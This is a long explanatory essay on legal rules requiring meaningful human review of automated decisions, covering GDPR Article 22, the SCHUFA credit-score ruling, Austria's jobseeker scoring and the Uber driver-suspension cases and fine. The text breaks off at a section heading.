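# Human final authority over AI decisions: what the law requires, and when the safeguard fails

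## What it means in law for a human to make the final decision

Many laws let software influence a serious decision about a person only if a human makes the final decision. This condition appears in European data protection law and the EU's AI Act, and a similar demand recurs in the debate over autonomous weapons. Its effect depends heavily on when the human steps in, what she knows at that moment and whether she can change the result.

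For example, a man applies online for a €10,000 loan, and the bank's software estimates from his data how likely he is to repay.

Suppose software scores a loan application and recommends refusal, and a loan officer then reads the application and decides. The score is an *advisory output*, meaning it has no effect until a person acts on it. Lawyers and engineers call this arrangement a *human in the loop*.

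The bank could instead let the software send out its decisions at five o'clock each day, while the officer watches a list of them and may stop any she dislikes. She is then a *human on the loop*, meaning that the system acts by itself but she can intervene.

If a bank's software refuses a loan and no employee takes part in the decision, the refusal is a *solely automated decision*, one that the bank makes about a person without meaningful human involvement.

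*Final decision authority* is the power and the practical ability to accept, change or reject the software's output before it takes effect. The officer has it in the advisory arrangement, but may not have it when she watches the list. The practical ability matters as much as the formal power, because an officer with four hundred files to review in one afternoon has the power but can't really use it. A loan leaves at least some time between the output and its effect, but there may be almost none in a *coupled sensor-robot system*, where software turns sensor readings directly into physical action.

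The loop labels are also rather coarse. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts such arrangements by how much input the machine requires from the person. Its example is a car's route planner, which can show the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work through the trip with him from the choice of destination onwards. A driver shown only one route can reject it but cannot otherwise influence the result. A loan officer whose screen has only "confirm" and "cancel" buttons is in the same position. She can block a refusal, but she cannot offer the applicant a smaller loan over a longer term, which may be what a sensible banker would have done.

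### Three jobs for the same officer

The law can use this officer for three different purposes, and it is easy to run them together.

One legal effect of human review is to take a decision outside the rules on automated decisions. Those rules cover only what software decides alone, so they do not apply if a bank officer properly reviews the applicant's file before the bank answers. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) points out that a bank that reads the law narrowly may then decide it need not tell the applicant about the automated part. An applicant who does not know about the software cannot complain that the human review was a sham.

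Another is to satisfy a condition for using the system. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and divides the work between the *provider*, which develops or markets the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Here the rules require the officer's presence, so it doesn't exempt anyone from them.

The last way for a human to make the final decision is to hear a challenge afterwards. For example, software refuses a loan, the applicant asks for a person, and an officer reopens the file. The applicant can now take part, because he knows about the decision and can explain what the data left out. When an officer reviews the software's recommendation in advance, the applicant may never learn that the officer exists.

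### Article 22 and its origins

France's data protection law of 1978 included an early version of the rule that software alone should not judge a person. Article 15 of the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 extended the idea across the member states. The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, repealed the Directive and restated the rule as Article 22.

Under Article 22, people have the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The article expressly includes profiling, the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as someone's economic situation, reliability or performance at work.

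The main official interpretation of the article is the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which lawyers usually cite by its file number, WP251. The Working Party, the EU's advisory body on data protection until the European Data Protection Board replaced it, revised the guidelines in February 2018. Regulators give them weight, but they do not bind courts.

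The Article 29 Working Party read the "right" as a general prohibition, which protects people even if they never claim it, though the word suggests they must. It based this partly on Recital 71 in the GDPR's preamble, which lists the situations in which the law "should" allow solely automated decisions. Such a list makes little sense unless the law forbids these decisions in other situations. So the bank has to follow the rule even if the applicant has never heard of it.

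The rule covers only decisions with serious effects. A legal effect changes someone's rights or status, as when an automated system cancels a contract, denies a housing benefit that the law grants or refuses a person entry to a country. "Similarly significant" is vaguer. The Directive referred only to decisions that significantly affect a person, and the guidelines interpret the added "similarly" to mean that the impact must be comparable to a legal one. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the loan qualifies. According to the guidelines, most targeted advertising does not qualify, but repeated advertisements for high-interest loans may if they are aimed at people already in financial difficulty.

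A bank may let software decide alone under three exceptions: if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. The necessity exception does not apply if a less intrusive method would be effective. Under the guidelines, the number of applications can make automation necessary, for example if an employer receives tens of thousands for one post and cannot draw up a shortlist without software. A lender with a similar number of applications would presumably make the same argument. The conditions are stricter for especially sensitive data, such as health data.

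Under Article 22, a bank that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express his point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a statute instead, the statute must contain suitable safeguards. The bank must also tell the applicant that software makes the decision and give him meaningful information about the logic involved. In the guidelines' credit example, the lender must be able to explain the score even if it bought the score from a credit reference agency. A right to an explanation of the individual decision appears only in Recital 71, and lawyers disagree about its force.

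### Why a token review does not count

If Article 22 does not apply once a human is involved, a bank will be tempted to take the cheapest course, which is to add a human and change nothing else.

The Article 29 Working Party says in its guidelines that a controller (the organisation that determines why and how to process personal data) cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR "by fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the software's profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision remains solely automated. To count as human involvement, the review must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and that person should consider all the relevant data. Controllers should also record how far humans take part, and at what stage, in the written risk assessment that the GDPR requires for such systems.

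The working definition of *meaningful human involvement* is therefore review by someone with the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different result. The guidelines don't list time, but it is necessary because nobody can consider all the relevant data in ten seconds. The opposite is *rubber-stamping*, where the reviewer approves outputs without forming their own judgment.

On this test, the advisory arrangement at the bank falls outside Article 22 only if the officer actually weighs factors other than the score. The five o'clock arrangement is harder to classify because the officer could have stopped the refusal. But if she never opened the file, she had no influence on it, and the guidelines' reasoning suggests that the refusal was solely automated. A colleague's refusal that she did open and think about may be treated differently, even though the same software sent both.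 The decisive step may also already have happened when someone else calculated the score, a difficulty the EU's Court of Justice had to address in the SCHUFA case.

The United Kingdom has since written the test into statute. The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), as amended by a 2025 act, defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The amendment also drops the general prohibition on such decisions. It keeps restrictions for sensitive data and a few other cases, but otherwise software may decide alone as long as the person is informed and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The required human involvement therefore comes after the decision instead of before it. Ministers may specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. On 28 January 2026, the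 new articles were in force only for making such regulations.

The EU may yet loosen its own rule, though the 2016 wording still applies for now. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the European Commission wants to abandon the general ban as part of its "Digital Omnibus" amendments. The member states seem to have been less keen. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, reported in March that an early compromise text in the Council appeared to remove the Commission's changes to Article 22. The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks with the European Parliament will start once its members agree a position.

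### What the human is for

Lawmakers give several reasons for wanting a person to make the final decision, and not all of them call for the same kind of person. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) identifies three reasons in the literature that bear on fairness.

The most practical argument for human review is that a person can catch mistakes, including biased ones. Police forces, for instance, use software to pick out possible criminals from airline passenger records. The software yields only probabilities, so officers review its results before deciding whether to investigate a traveller further. Corrêa and colleagues also list objections: the reviewer may rely too much on the system, or may lack the time or knowledge to challenge it. Levitina adds that reviewers bring their own prejudices, so a human check can introduce errors as well as remove them.

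Another reason for requiring a human decision is respect for the person affected. A system that scores people by their resemblance to others can miss what is particular about one of them. Suppose the loan applicant missed three payments, all while he was in hospital. Software that counts missed payments will include those three, but an officer can ask what happened. Even if she still refuses the loan, he has at least put his case to somebody who could understand it.

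The remaining reason is that somebody should be answerable. Software has no legal personality, cannot compensate a victim, and is not deterred by the threat of a penalty. But this argument is weaker than it seems for a bank, because the bank has legal personality and the GDPR holds it accountable whether or not an officer signed the refusal. The officer is useful as an identifiable person who can give reasons, rather than as someone to sue.

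These aims can conflict. If the software predicts repayment better than the officer does, her corrections may make the bank's decisions worse on average. Someone who cares only about errors would then remove her from the process, while someone who thinks the applicant deserves a hearing would keep her. Empathy can also conflict with equal treatment, since the officer may show more understanding to applicants who remind her of herself. Allowing appeals shows applicants respect, but it corrects mistakes only for those who appeal.

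Answerability is the easiest aim to satisfy on its own, and so the most open to abuse. A bank can put a reviewer's name on every refusal without catching a single error. Chiodo and colleagues describe the result using the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, a human reviewer can absorb blame and protect a faulty system, which stays in use. Giving the reviewer a larger role does not entirely solve this. In the analysis by Chiodo and colleagues, more exchanges between person and machine make it easier to see how a result came about but harder to say who is responsible for it.

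Giving a person authority over the final decision does not remove *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what it fails to flag. For example, a writer is free to overrule a spellchecker, but he may accept its "correction" of an unusual surname even though the right spelling is on the business card in front of him. He may also miss that he typed "form" for "from" because the program didn't underline it.

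A loan officer can meet every formal requirement in the guidelines and still fail in the same way. She has the authority to change the decision, knows the business and has the whole file open on her screen, yet she agrees with the score. Levitina argues that the GDPR leaves a gap because it demands meaningful intervention but sets no standards for the quality of the reviewer's own decisions. She proposes that controllers assess their reviewers as well as their software. An obvious first measure is the *override rate*, the share of outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, but it is hard to interpret by itself. An officer who changes one refusal in a thousand may have stopped reading the files, or she may be working with very good software.

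## SCHUFA credit scores: when a score counts as the decision

Many banks buy their applicants' scores from a credit agency. If a bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, a low score settles the application before even a careful loan officer opens the file. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on such a case, C-634/21, on 7 December 2023, and held that the agency's score can itself be the automated decision that Article 22 of the GDPR restricts.

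### The refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness to banks and other businesses but does not make loans itself. Its scores estimate how likely someone is to repay, on the assumption that they will behave as people with similar characteristics have in the past.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96%, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and outlined its methods in broad terms. It would not disclose which factors it had counted or how it had weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual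 decisions.

In October 2018, OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who declined to order SCHUFA to do more. She appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was already a decision under Article 22. SCHUFA asked the Court to reject the question, partly because it said it had told OQ enough and had already erased the score, but the Court answered it.

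This was the Court's first ruling on Article 22. Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* explains that companies had until then assumed Article 22 did not apply if a person made the final decision, even if that person relied heavily on the score. It also says that a bank employee made the final decision on OQ's loan. The judgment mentions no such employee, and the Court's reasoning does not depend on whether there was one.

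### How a number became a decision

The Court asked whether there was a decision, whether it was based solely on automated processing, and whether its effect on the applicant was serious enough for Article 22.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court interpreted the word broadly. Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts that change their legal position, and under Recital 71 a decision "may include a measure". The Court concluded that the word can cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation, even though that result is only a number one company sends to another.

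The Court found in one paragraph that the processing was solely automated, since software calculated the score and nobody disputed that this was profiling. It looked for automation in the score rather than in the bank's refusal, which means that human review at the bank cannot take the decision outside Article 22. An employee who properly reviewed the file could do that if the refusal were the decision, but she cannot make the score any less automated because SCHUFA's software calculates it before she starts her review.

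The remaining question was how the score affected the applicant. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. The Court of Justice relied on this finding without testing it, and concluded that a score with such a determining role affects the applicant at least significantly. As Verfassungsblog observes, the score counts as a decision because of how banks act on it.

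The Court then reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory step, OQ could not get an explanation of it from either SCHUFA or the bank. SCHUFA could say it had made no decision and so did not have to explain the logic involved, and a bank generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. A lender and a credit agency could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

The Court therefore held that an agency's automated score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person scored.

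Credit scoring could still be legal after this ruling, but SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions to Article 22, because the Court of Justice confirmed the Article 29 Working Party's view that the article is a prohibition. The only possible exception before the Wiesbaden court was Paragraph 31 of Germany's federal data protection act, which lets a business use a score only if, among other things, the data behind it are demonstrably relevant to the prediction and consist of more than the person's address. But Paragraph 31 regulates the *use* of scores, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it could authorise anyone to produce them. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court, and warned that SCHUFA would automatically be in breach of Article 22 without a valid legal basis.

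The ruling also means that an applicant who wants her whole case reconsidered may have to persuade both SCHUFA and the bank. She has a right to human intervention "on the part of the controller", which for the score is SCHUFA. A SCHUFA employee can correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score, but the loan has to be granted by a bank officer, who cannot recalculate the score.

### What "draws strongly" leaves open

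The Court set no threshold for strong reliance. "Almost all cases" was the finding about German banks, and the judgment contains no percentage.

A high refusal rate among applicants with low scores does not by itself show that a bank relies heavily on the score. Suppose a bank refuses 970 of every 1,000 such applicants. Many of those refused may also have low incomes or large debts, and an officer who never saw the scores might have refused 900 of them. The bank could argue that it used its own judgment, which tends to agree with the score. A better measure would be how often the score changed the decision among applicants who were otherwise alike. Applicants do not have the data to calculate this, though the bank may.

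The Wiesbaden finding also covered only low scores. According to Verfassungsblog, lenders in many cases weigh several factors but automatically refuse anyone below a certain score. The Court's concern with effects suggests that, even at the same bank, a score could count as the decision for an applicant below that cutoff but as only one factor in the decision for an applicant above it.

The Court also did not say who must prove that a lender relied heavily on a score. It did note that a controller must be able to show that it complies with the GDPR's basic principles. One could infer that the agency must show that its customers do not rely too heavily on its scores, but that reads a lot into a general duty. If the applicant bears the burden instead, she must prove the bank's lending pattern with only her own refusal letter as evidence.

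The agency may not know how its customers use the scores. Yet it must tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, as Verfassungsblog points out, so it has to know in advance whether a score will count as one. Employers and insurance companies also use credit scores, in ways the agency may not foresee. The agency could require its customers by contract to disclose how they use the scores. But a bank that admits to relying on them heavily creates legal trouble for the agency, so banks have a reason to understate their reliance.

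A simpler solution, which Verfassungsblog also considers, is to treat every credit agency's score as a decision. The model would be the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers for a reasonable fee, with the key factors that lowered them, regardless of how the scores are later used. There would then be no need to argue about how heavily a lender relied on a score. However, the American rule only requires disclosure, whereas Article 22 starts from a prohibition. Applying Article 22 to every score would also cover scores that lenders barely consider.

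### Whether advice can be a decision

The judgment fits poorly with the ordinary difference between advising and deciding. SCHUFA's score had no effect until the lender acted, which would normally make it advice. A surveyor who reports that a house is sinking does not refuse the mortgage, even if the bank nearly always refuses it after such a report. It would be odd if his reports became decisions because banks found them reliable. Yet under the Court's test, an agency's advice can become a decision because of how its customers act on it, even though the agency does not control them, and this is more likely when the advice is good.

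The reply is that Article 22 protects people from the effects of automated processing, whatever the companies involved call each step. Once an applicant has a low score, refusal is nearly certain. The comparison with a surveyor is also weaker than it first appears. A surveyor has been inside the house, and the buyer can ask him why he thinks it is sinking. Article 22 would not cover his report, even if the bank followed it exactly, because a person wrote it. OQ's score of 85.96% came from software, and the company that ran the software would not tell her how the score was calculated.

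This seems the stronger argument, at least where the score actually determines the outcome. Lenders could still use scores as advice, but their officers would have to consider income, savings or the reason for a missed payment, and sometimes lend to people with low scores. Adding an officer who always follows the score would make no difference. The Working Party reached a similar result when it refused to count token reviewers, but it examined what the reviewer contributes, while the Court looked at the point where the outcome became practically fixed.

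### Austria's jobseeker scores

Noguera expects the ruling to affect other fields, including insurance, housing and employment. An Austrian case about jobseekers soon tested the ruling in an organisation that both calculated the score and employed the people who used it.

Austria's public employment service, AMS, had developed software to estimate each jobseeker's chances of finding work. It used data such as age, sex, nationality, education, health limitations and previous employment, and sorted people into three groups. The top group had at least a 66% chance of working for three months within the next seven. The bottom group had less than a 25% chance of working for six months within two years, and everyone else was in the middle group. AMS planned to concentrate its more expensive support, such as training, on the middle group. Advisers could change a jobseeker's classification, so they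 formally made the final decision.

Austria's data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020, effective from the start of 2021. It doubted that the advisers' role would stop them from simply adopting the software's results. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the prohibition in December 2020, accepting that the adviser made the decision. The authority appealed.

On 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set aside the Federal Administrative Court's ruling. It held that an adviser's formal final say did not by itself keep the system outside Article 22. If the calculated chances largely determined which group the adviser put a jobseeker in, the calculation could itself be the automated decision. The court sent the case back for the Federal Administrative Court to examine how much the calculation would actually influence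 advisers.

Only part of the reasoning in SCHUFA applies to AMS. AMS held both the model and the jobseeker's file, so it could not claim, as a bank might, that it did not know how the model worked. But the argument about the score's practical effect applies just as well. An adviser with a short appointment has little reason to reconsider the group already shown on her screen, especially if she must justify any change.

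The test is also hard to apply before a system is in regular use. The Wiesbaden court could describe what banks already did with low scores. A court that rules before then has no such record and must predict the advisers' behaviour from their instructions, their training and the time they have for each person.

### What the agency must explain

The SCHUFA judgment would entitle an applicant like OQ to information about the logic of her score, but it did not settle how much she could demand. SCHUFA had already described its methods in general terms. The Court of Justice addressed the question of how much on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the customer had failed an automated creditworthiness assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet.

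The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so an agency cannot satisfy this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. For example, an agency might tell an applicant that her score would have been high enough without a particular unpaid bill. If she had already paid that bill, she could contest the record.

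The Court based the right to an explanation on Article 15, the binding provision on access to personal data, so lawyers no longer have to rely on Recital 71.

The Court also limited the trade secrecy defence that SCHUFA had used against OQ. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests case by case. An Austrian rule that generally denied access to protect trade secrets was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

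However, this right to an explanation covers automated decisions, so it also depends on what "draws strongly" means. If the lender treats the score as one factor among many, the applicant may be unable to demand the explanation from the agency.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

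Article 22 now begins with a "right not to be subject to" solely automated decisions, and then lists the exceptions. The Commission proposes to reverse the order and state that such decisions are allowed if one of the listed conditions is met. It would leave the conditions mostly unchanged but relax the one that matters most to lenders, that the decision be "necessary for entering into, or performance of, a contract". At present, a bank can fail to show necessity if a loan officer could make the decision, because that is often an effective and less intrusive method. Under the proposal, a bank could meet this condition even if a person could have made the decision.

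The Commission describes this as a gain in legal certainty. *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (Vorniceanu, 2026) presents an objection from Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy officer at EDRi. She argues that if necessity depends on how a company has designed its service, automation becomes lawful simply because the business model depends on it. A lender would then strengthen its legal case by closing its branches and dismissing its loan officers.

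The proposal would not undo the SCHUFA judgment, because it changes when automated decisions are allowed and does not redefine "decision". It could make the judgment matter less, though, because a score that counts as a decision needs an exception, and the contract exception would become easier to satisfy. Applicants would keep their rights to an explanation and to human intervention, but more of them would deal with a person only after the software had refused them.

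An early Council compromise text seemed to drop the Commission's changes, EDRi reported, but part of the idea reappeared in a compromise draft of 21 May 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Recital 38 of that draft seems to describe Article 22 as a right again, but it also states that a controller may automate a decision even if a human could take it. Where several automated solutions would be equally effective, the controller should choose the less intrusive one. This test compares automated solutions only with each other, not with a decision by a loan officer.

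Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) notes that recitals can influence how courts interpret a law but are not binding in the same way as articles. It also reports that much of the GDPR reform that survived in the Council had moved into recitals and regulators' guidance. A bank could cite Recital 38 in court, but the judges would still have to apply the word "necessary" in the article.

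The Council of the EU agreed its position on 21 October 2026, covering topics including pseudonymised data, excessive access requests and a 96-hour deadline for reporting data breaches. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, does not mention automated decisions in its summary of the GDPR changes, so the May draft is only a rough guide to what the governments now want from Article 22.

Parliament has not yet adopted its own position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft in June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The joint draft largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier civil liberties draft. Barczentewicz, in *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*, counts more than 1,000 amendments to the package and expects negotiations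 to continue into 2027.

The political groups are also divided. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* cites the privacy group noyb, which says most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, while the centre-left has defended the existing ones and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. EU leaders want to finish all the simplification packages by the end of 2027.

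## Uber driver suspensions: what counts as a meaningful human review

Uber runs the software, employs the reviewers and ends drivers' contracts itself, so it cannot argue, as SCHUFA could about refused loans, that someone else made the decision. The disputes about its drivers concern whether human reviewers took part and what they contributed. In 2023 an Amsterdam court examined a review team that seemed to have contributed very little. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber for decisions that it found had involved no person.

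### The risk team in Kraków

Four drivers lost their Uber accounts after the company concluded that they had committed fraud. Uber told them that the decision was final. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, the messages to three of the drivers gave no details of the alleged fraud, while the fourth driver received a description of the behaviour behind the decision.

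The drivers argued in court that software alone had dismissed them. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 4 April 2023, when it gave three judgments on claims by London drivers against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary in a Dutch law journal).

Uber told the court that it decided such cases in two steps. Software called ERAF first checked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's information before confirming or ruling out fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the team worked in Kraków and that Uber claimed it had investigated every case manually. As Uber described it, this was a respectable review because it came before the final decision, drew on more than the software's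 output, and allowed the reviewers to reject the accusation.

The court did not accept this account for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how the reviewers influenced the outcome, and nothing showed that anyone had contacted these drivers or asked for their side of the story. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then decided on the basis of that conversation. It concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than a "purely symbolic act". (WageIndicator's summary ends by stating the opposite, that people were meaningfully involved in every case, but this contradicts its own account of the court's reasons as well as BDK Advokati's. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* also reports that the court found the reviews symbolic.)

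The remaining driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed it. The court found it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened.

Uber won one case and lost three, although it used the same software and protocols in all four. In the case it won, the interview showed what a reviewer had actually done, whereas a protocol only describes what reviewers are supposed to do. The court found that Uber, which had the records, had failed to show that its Kraków team had considered the other three files. It did not find that the team had ignored them.

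An interview is an imperfect test of meaningful review, though. A reviewer can listen to a driver and then confirm the software's decision regardless, or find a mistake in the trip records without calling anyone. But an interview lets the driver supply information that the software never had, and it leaves evidence that a court can check.

Because of this finding, the court also held that Uber had to tell the three drivers which factors it had taken into account and, at an aggregate level, how it had weighted them. Uber objected that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters, but the court held that these concerns could not justify withholding everything. The drivers' union, ADCU, reported in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* that the Amsterdam District Court later found Uber had disobeyed the order in two drivers' cases.

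The driver whom Uber had interviewed received no such explanation, because the court interpreted the right to one as covering only solely automated decisions. Metikoš argues that the GDPR's wording also allows a broader reading, and points out that Austria's data protection authority granted a similar request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. His objection seems right in practical terms. A conscientious employee who confirmed the software's result may have relied on the same wrong data, so the driver may still need to know why the software flagged him.

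### A fine for decisions without a reviewer

The second case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

On 17 August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000. Reuters, which reviewed the decision, described the fine as the second-largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

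The decision concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers' accounts when they flagged suspected fraud, such as taking an unnecessary detour to raise the fare or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Low customer ratings also led to temporary suspension, and persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these suspensions and deactivations.

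According to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch data protection authority based the fine on Articles 13 and 22 of the GDPR. Article 13 requires a company to inform people when it collects their data, and Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations.

Uber disputes the authority's account of permanent deactivations for low ratings. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that its policies include human review and a chance for drivers to challenge a suspension. It described the fraud suspensions as usually brief, so its public defense of them seems to be mainly that they did little harm, rather than that a person made the decisions.

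The authority argues that those suspensions deprive drivers of their income from Uber for as long as the block lasts, which is hard to dismiss. A driver who has leased a car and cannot work from Friday to Sunday may lose the most profitable days of his week, and he does not recover those earnings when Uber reopens his account on Monday.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because so few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and the fraud suspensions, which may have been far more numerous. We also can't infer how many drivers lost work from the number of complainants. Rijo (2026) notes in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the authority has not published a total.

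The authority calculated the fine from turnover, so its size is a poor guide to the number of drivers. Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion. The legal maximum is 4% of that, or roughly €1.78 billion, and the fine comes to about 1.85%. Uber has appealed, so it is now for the courts to decide whether the fine is proportionate. On 8 October the EDPB reported that there was no final judicial decision.

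The authority had not published the full decision when the company Kaamel published its commentary, *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*. The announcement did not mention whether Uber had relied on an exception in Article 22, such as necessity for a contract. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers, told Reuters it was preparing a class action, so a separate claim for damages may follow.

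The 2026 case differs from the 2023 case in more than the size of the penalty. In 2023, the court examined what the human reviewers contributed. The 2026 fine is for decisions that, according to the authority, had no human reviewers, so the authority did not need to decide how good a review must be. A company that responded to the fine by hiring a team like the one in Kraków would still face the objection the court made in 2023.

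### Four attempts at a definition

By then the Dutch authority had published guidance on what makes human review meaningful. The guidance came out in July 2025, three years after the last of the Uber incidents. The press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), presents it as practical help for organisations designing a review. The consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), released that March, explains the authority's thinking at greater length. The draft describes itself as a tool rather than a checklist, and it does not bind courts.

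Three other sets of legally binding rules address the same problem. The shortest is Article 22A of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026. It barely defines "meaningful human involvement", but it requires anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions are more specific. They apply to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, a human decision-maker in matters such as lending, housing and work, including suspension and dismissal. Technology does not count as replacing a human if a person understands its output, analyses that output together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use technology covered by the regulations have until January 2027 to comply.

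The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who get their work through platforms such as Uber, and member states must put it into national law by 2 December 2026. Article 10 requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Under the other three laws, human involvement determines whether the rules on automated decisions apply at all.

### What the reviewer knows

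Under the Dutch draft, reviewers should consider all the relevant facts, including those the algorithm does not use. If they cannot, the decision may still count as solely automated. In one of its examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, when he had been to the dentist. In another, a delivery service's algorithm uses the customer's rating to select complaints for investigation. A human then reads the complaint, because a vague one may come from a customer who only wants to harass the driver. This second example is directly relevant to Uber drivers' low ratings, since an average of 4.2 stars does not show why passengers were unhappy.

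California also requires the reviewer to look beyond the output. The British definition does not, though a court might well read such a requirement into "meaningful". The directive helps the reviewer indirectly, because a driver who knows the platform's reason can send in the receipt or the photograph that answers it. Under Article 11, as Kaamel summarises it, the platform must give reasons for its decision and, if the driver asks for a review, must normally send a precise and substantiated reply within two weeks.

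The draft also covers how the screen presents the facts, which none of the three legal definitions does. People tend to hold on to whatever they see first, so a file that opens with "potential fraudster" has already influenced the reviewer. A risk score in red has a similar effect. More data does not necessarily help, because an algorithm may use hundreds or thousands of data points, more than anyone can weigh. Presumably the reviewer should see the trip before the score, if she needs the score at all.

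A competent reviewer understands both the algorithm's output and the kind of case being decided. California's test is whether the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output. The Dutch draft includes this test too, and suggests that the reviewer should know some basic statistics and how often the algorithm is wrong. Its second test is whether the reviewer could make the decision without the algorithm. For a suspected detour in London, that might require somebody who knows about the city's road closures. A fraud analyst in Kraków could understand the score perfectly without knowing that a bridge was shut. If no single person has both kinds of knowledge, the draft suggests a team.

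### The power to disagree

All of these rules except the British one expressly require that the reviewer be able to overrule the software. The Dutch authority adds that formal permission to do so is not enough. In one of its examples, a manager receives an automated warning about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but nobody has shown him how to correct the system.

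Fear is probably a more common obstacle. Public employment offices in Poland used an algorithm to profile jobseekers, and staff could correct the result. But according to their handbook, the system recorded every change, and a trainer reportedly warned that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely changed the result. The Dutch draft uses the case to argue that organisations should not punish reviewers for honest mistakes, though they should still assess the quality of the reviews.

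The Platform Work Directive turns part of this into law. The people who oversee a platform's automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to override decisions, and the directive protects them against dismissal or discipline for doing that job. California's definition also requires that a reviewer have authority to change the decision, but it doesn't include any protection for reviewers who use it.

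Rules that protect reviewers from dismissal or discipline do not stop a platform from making it tedious to disagree with the system. For instance, the platform could let a reviewer confirm a suspension with one click but require a page of reasons to lift it.

### Before or after the block

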